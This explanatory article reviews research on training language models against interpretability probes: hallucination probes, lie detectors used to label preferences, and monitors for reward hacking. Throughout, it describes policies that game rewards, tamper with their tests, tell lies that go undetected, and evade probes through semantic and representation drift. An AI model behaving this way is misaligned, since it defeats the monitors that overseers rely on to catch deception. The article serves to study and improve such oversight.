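Scores on ten standard benchmarks hardly changed. The largest change was a drop from 69.2 to 67.2 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But with the benchmark software used, the original Gemma scored only 23.3 percent on MATH and 72.3 percent on GSM8K, while its developers report 83.8 and 94.4 percent. Because this setup underestimated the model's ability so much, it could also have missed some loss of ability.

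The main weakness in the evidence is that almost all of it depends on one grader, Gemini, which found the claims, labelled them, graded the responses used to train the reward probes and measured the final result. If Gemini consistently accepts some kind of false claim, the probes would learn to accept it, the policy would learn to make it, and the evaluation would count it as true. Prasad and colleagues audited labels by hand to reduce this risk. Using a second grader with different faults would have been a stronger test.

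They also mention a rare failure in which repeated corrections pushed an answer so far from normal text that it broke down.

### Two ways to beat a probe

A policy can raise its score without improving its behaviour by writing text that the probe scores too highly, or by changing its own hidden states so that the probe gives the same text a higher score. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, call these semantic evasion and representation evasion.

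Reading the probes from a frozen copy blocks representation evasion. During training, the original Gemma processes each response, and the reward probes read its hidden states instead of the policy's:

score = probe(hidden states of the original model on the response)

The policy's weights can now affect the score only through the words the policy writes. The frozen copy and its probes therefore work like a small, fixed reward model. They also have the same weakness, since the policy may still write text that exploits the probes' mistakes.

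Prasad and colleagues have some evidence against each kind of evasion. Gemini's verdicts on the responses improved during training, mostly in the first 300 steps, so the policy was not just learning to write text that only the probes rated highly. After training, they used the reward probes on the policy's own hidden states to choose among 32 responses, and the success rates were almost the same as with the frozen copy. This test used only one training run, but it suggests that the policy's hidden states had kept their meaning for these probes.

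Their explanation is that changing the behaviour was easier for the policy than evading the probes. They add that this might not hold with further training.

### A correctness probe as the whole reward

The Stanford student project *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, June 2026) found a case where exploiting the probe was easier. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must use each of three or four given numbers once in an equation that reaches a target number. A program can check every answer, so they could see exactly when the probe was wrong.

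The researchers first trained the model for 100 steps with the program's correctness check as the reward. A linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning then predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.98. Using the probe to choose the best of 16 answers raised accuracy to 67.0 percent, from 54.9 percent with one sample.

Then they made the probe's output the only reward and trained for another 100 steps.

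| Step | Probe score | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

The probe's score and the model's accuracy stayed close together for about 30 steps. The score then climbed almost to its maximum while accuracy fell by a total of 25 percentage points. A second run, which started from the model before any reinforcement learning, went wrong from the beginning and ended with a probe score of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.17.

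Correct solutions in the probe's training data tended to share a style of presentation, so the probe had partly learned to detect that style. In the second run, every answer was written heavily in that style, compared with 15 percent after ordinary training. The correlation between style and correctness fell from 0.32 to 0.03. The AUC of 0.98 was measured on answers in which style and correctness were still correlated, so it could not be used to predict this change.

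The probe read a separate copy of the model, but Yeung and Ramaswamy replaced that copy with the latest version of the policy every round, so it was not frozen in Goodfire's sense. The policy's hidden states could also drift towards higher probe scores. They tested for a change in the hidden states by pushing them along the probe's direction. Before probe training, this push affected accuracy no more than a push in a random direction. Afterwards, its advantage over a random push was 4, 8 and −5 points at three strengths, measured on about 100 partial solutions. They took this as a sign that training had given the direction some control over the model's answers, but the evidence is weak.

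They also tried two ways of limiting the probe's influence, starting from the model before reinforcement learning:

| Reward and selection | Accuracy of first answer |
|---|---|
| Verifier only | 58.3 |
| Verifier × probe | 61.1 |
| Verifier, using only the four answers of eight that the probe rates highest | 59.8 |

Multiplying by the verifier's score caps the reward for a wrong answer at 0.1, whatever the probe's output. Neither version collapsed, and neither gain was statistically significant when the researchers counted one answer per problem.

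Their fourth proposal was to use the probe only as a baseline, taking each answer's baseline from the probe's scores for the other answers to the same prompt. They wrote the code but never ran the comparison. This design should be safe for the same reason as the similar one that Choi and colleagues tested.

The contrast with feature rewards has several possible causes. The student project used a model with one twenty-fourth as many parameters, a weak KL penalty, a copy that changed during training and no separate check on the text, and it ran each experiment only once. The tasks may also matter, because a 12-billion-parameter model can easily express uncertainty about a claim. For a very small model that solves about half of its puzzles, copying a style may be far easier than improving its arithmetic.

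### Lie detectors that label training data

Applying the probe to a frozen network does not prevent evasion when lies are rewarded. Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using 65,000 prompts, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. They assumed that ordinary annotators prefer the deceptive answer unless alerted to the lie. The alerts came from a linear probe that was trained on 5 percent of the data and applied to the middle layer of the original model.

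The researchers used the probe only for labelling. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. They turned these values into preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula, so an undetected lie was preferred to a truthful answer 73 percent of the time. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with either DPO or GRPO. DPO trained the model directly on the fixed pairs of answers, while GRPO sampled new answers and scored them with a reward model trained on the same pairs.

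Three conditions determined whether the trained policy was honest:

- **Detection rate.** With GRPO, policies lied in more than 85 percent of their answers when the probe caught fewer than about 70 to 75 percent of lies. In one run with a detection rate of 57 percent, 93 percent of the answers were lies. With a detection rate of 95 percent, 8 percent were.
- **Exploration.** DPO policies lied less than 25 percent of the time at realistic detection rates. They never saw how their own new answers scored, so they had little chance to discover which lies went undetected.
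- **The KL penalty.** At a detection rate of around 70 percent, a strong penalty brought GRPO's lying close to zero. With a weak penalty, about 90 percent of the answers were undetected lies.

A short calculation shows that GRPO policies weren't simply tolerating the risk of being caught. If a probe catches a fraction t of lies at random, the average lie is worth

2 × (1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Telling the truth earns a reward of 1, so honesty has a higher expected reward than lying whenever the probe catches more than a third of lies. At a detection rate of 57 percent, the average lie would earn 0.29. The policy lied anyway because it had learned to tell the kinds of lies that the probe missed. When a probe is used in training, its average detection rate matters less than whether its misses follow a pattern.

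Many of the deceptive answers had probe scores just below the threshold but well above those of truthful answers, so a stricter threshold would have caught them, but with more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend detection rates above 90 percent, limited exploration, a strong KL penalty towards an honest model and a separate monitor that is not used in training. They are unsure how the results would change with scale. Probes detect lies better from the hidden states of larger models, but reward models built on larger models may need fewer examples to learn which lies the probe misses. Developers of reasoning models also tend to use weak KL penalties.

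Papadatos and Freedman's sycophancy penalty had avoided most of these problems by using best-of-N instead of training.

### Probes on the model being trained

Wong and colleagues tested the more exposed setup, in which the probe reads the hidden states of the policy as it learns. They argue that this is more realistic for large training runs because the alternative requires running a second copy of the model.

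They built three tasks in which Qwen3-4B learned to reward hack, earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend. In a coding task, the model could interfere with its own tests. In a medical task, it earned half the full reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In a biography task, adding false details could raise the total score. They ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds.

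The simplest defence subtracts a penalty whenever a monitor flags an answer. In the coding task, most runs still learned to hack, whether the monitor was a probe or a large language model reading the text. To find out how the policies evaded the probe, Wong and colleagues measured drift:

drift = probe score from the policy's states − probe score from the original model's states

Drift is the score from the policy's hidden states minus the score from the original model's, for the same text. If an answer scores 0.5 from the policy's states and 0.8 from the original model's, the drift is −0.3. In runs with the simple penalty, drift reached −0.24 on average.

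The policies began with semantic evasion, hacking in ways that the probe had scored wrongly from the start. Their hidden states shifted only after hacking had become common. The shift occurred even though the training method only rewards some answers more than others and never calculates how to change the hidden states to lower the probe's score.

### Accuracy, patterned errors and the reward for honest work

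Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors with random errors by flipping some of the true labels. Even at 70 percent accuracy, these did as well as or better than the real monitors, which had been at least as accurate before training. A policy can't learn to exploit random errors, which agrees with the calculation for lie detectors above.

The rewards in the coding task show how accurate such a monitor must be. Code that runs earns 0.5, passing the tests earns another 3, and a flagged answer loses 3. Suppose the monitor is right 90 percent of the time and the policy can honestly solve 35 percent of problems. The average rewards are

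hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work earns more reward when the monitor's accuracy a is above 1 − s/2, where s is the solve rate. At a solve rate of 35 percent, the monitor has to be right more than 82.5 percent of the time. At 60 percent, the threshold falls to 70 percent.

The formula also suggests that easier problems should reduce hacking, and they did. Without a monitor, hacking occurred in all runs on the hard problems, compared with 60 percent of runs on the easiest set. When hacking occurred on easier problems, it started about 70 steps later on average.

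### Penalties, screening and more specific probes

As the monitor's penalty counted for more in the total reward, the policies hacked less but their hidden states drifted more. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and at its heaviest, 40 percent of runs broke down and produced only wrong answers.

Screening removes flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, so the policy gains nothing from lowering the probe's score on text it has already learned to write. Wong and colleagues found no drift, but in some runs the policy still hacked the reward in ways that the probe misclassified.

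A probe trained on hacks from three earlier coding runs was much better at preventing hacking. When those three runs were repeated with the probe, there was no hacking and no drift. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven new runs, but the drift was −0.32, larger than with the general-purpose probe. Behaviour can therefore look fine while the probe's readings become less reliable.

In the medical task, combining screening, a lower threshold and easier problems reduced agreement with wrong diagnoses by 22.4 percentage points compared with no monitor, to about the level of a policy trained without the faulty reward. In the biography task, the best probe design reduced hallucination by only 9 points, while the best text-reading judge reduced it by 86.2. The probe caught 68 percent of hallucinations in its training data but only about 30 percent of those that appeared as the policy learned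 to hack.

That last result is the closest comparison with feature rewards, because both projects used probes to reduce hallucinations. Goodfire trained its probes on Gemma's own answers to the same kinds of question, while this probe was trained on other data. The main biography reward also favoured false detail, so the probe worked against it, whereas nothing else in Goodfire's reward favoured hallucination.

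| Study | Hidden states from | Does anything besides probe errors reward bad behaviour? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Frozen original model | No | Fewer hallucinations, probes still useful |
| Yeung and Ramaswamy | Copy updated every round | No | Accuracy collapsed |
| Cundy and Gleave | Original model | Yes, undetected lies | Honest or deceptive, depending on the settings |
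| Wong and colleagues | Policy being trained | Yes, hacks | Simple penalties mostly failed, better designs helped |

Freezing the network that the probe reads prevented one kind of evasion but didn't determine whether training worked. The lie detector read the original model and still failed in some settings, while the medical probe read the changing policy and succeeded. The results fit better with the explanation that policies improved when good behaviour was the easiest way to get a high reward, and exploited the probe when its mistakes were easier to learn.

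### The case for probes as supervision

A probe may add nothing when a simple check is available, so the argument for training on probes is strongest where no such check exists. In July 2026, an experimenter planted a bug in the grader of a simple arithmetic task, and Qwen2.5-0.5B learned to exploit it. A probe separated the exploiting answers from honest ones with an AUC of 0.998, but comparing each answer with its prompt was enough to catch every exploit. When the experimenter changed the grader to rule out this exploit, the model got better at arithmetic rather than finding a subtler exploit that might have required a probe. The experimenter tested only one small model on one task and did not use the probe in training.

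Factual accuracy in long answers is different because fully checking every claim costs too much to repeat thousands of times. Developers who reject probes for this task must rely on fewer full checks, or on a judge that reads only the text. When Gemma judged its own corrections from the text, it did clearly worse than the probe. Some qualities may be even harder to judge from text, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested.

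Training on a readout of hidden states is also less new than it sounds, since standard reward models are such readouts and developers have trained policies on them for years. If a probe stops working after training, developers can fit a new one to the policy.

Prasad and colleagues describe their approach as working with the training process instead of fighting it. The probes only evaluate the text, and the policy learns on its own to write text that scores well. The reward probes still worked on the trained policy, which in their view shows that interpretability can guide training and still be useful as a test afterwards.

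### The case for keeping probes out of training

The opposing argument is that developers need at least one source of evidence that training hasn't touched. If training targets only what a model writes, they can check its hidden states for independent evidence. If training also targets a deception probe and the probe stops giving warnings, the model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may now deceive them in a way the probe can't detect. Developers can't use the probe to tell which has happened, and they have no deeper source of evidence to check.

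Commercial pressure makes this worse. A probe reward that appears to fix a bad behavior saves money immediately, while the damage to monitoring may go unnoticed until the monitor is needed. Developers might then adopt such rewards whenever nobody has proved them harmful, although it would be safer to require evidence that the monitors still work.

Keeping a second probe in reserve helps only if it has different weaknesses from the first. Wong and colleagues found shared weaknesses, though in judges that read text rather than in probes. When policies trained against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. On the same answers, the accuracy of three other judges not used in those runs fell by 30 to 34 points, because the policies had learned to exploit weaknesses that the judges shared.

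Refitting a probe repeatedly during training could be more harmful than leaving it fixed. If a policy learns to evade a fixed probe, a new probe may still work on its hidden states. But if developers keep fitting new probes and rewarding the policy for scoring well on them, training will leave only the evasions that no probe of that kind can detect.

### How far developers rely on these monitors

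Both sides' arguments depend on how useful the monitors are. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. The later layers are a model that reviews what the probes pass on, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and people. The paper also treats how to monitor models without encouraging evasion as a separate problem.

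*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These tools are more elaborate than the probes in the training experiments, but the same dispute applies to them.

Lindsey explains why signals read from hidden states are becoming more important, even if developers may have little to lose by training on them today. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As written reasoning reveals less, developers will depend more on what they can read from hidden states.

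The harm from spoiling a probe also depends on what the probe measures. If training made Goodfire's hallucination probes useless, the company could still check claims by web search, at about 90 times the price. A developer who spoiled a deception probe might have no other way to detect the deception it was catching. Results for hallucination probes therefore can't show whether training on a deception probe is safe.

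Prasad and colleagues tested whether their own reward probes still worked after training. To test the wider concern directly, researchers could fit probes for unrelated properties, such as deception or awareness of being tested, before training. They could then measure how well both those probes and newly fitted ones work on the trained policy.
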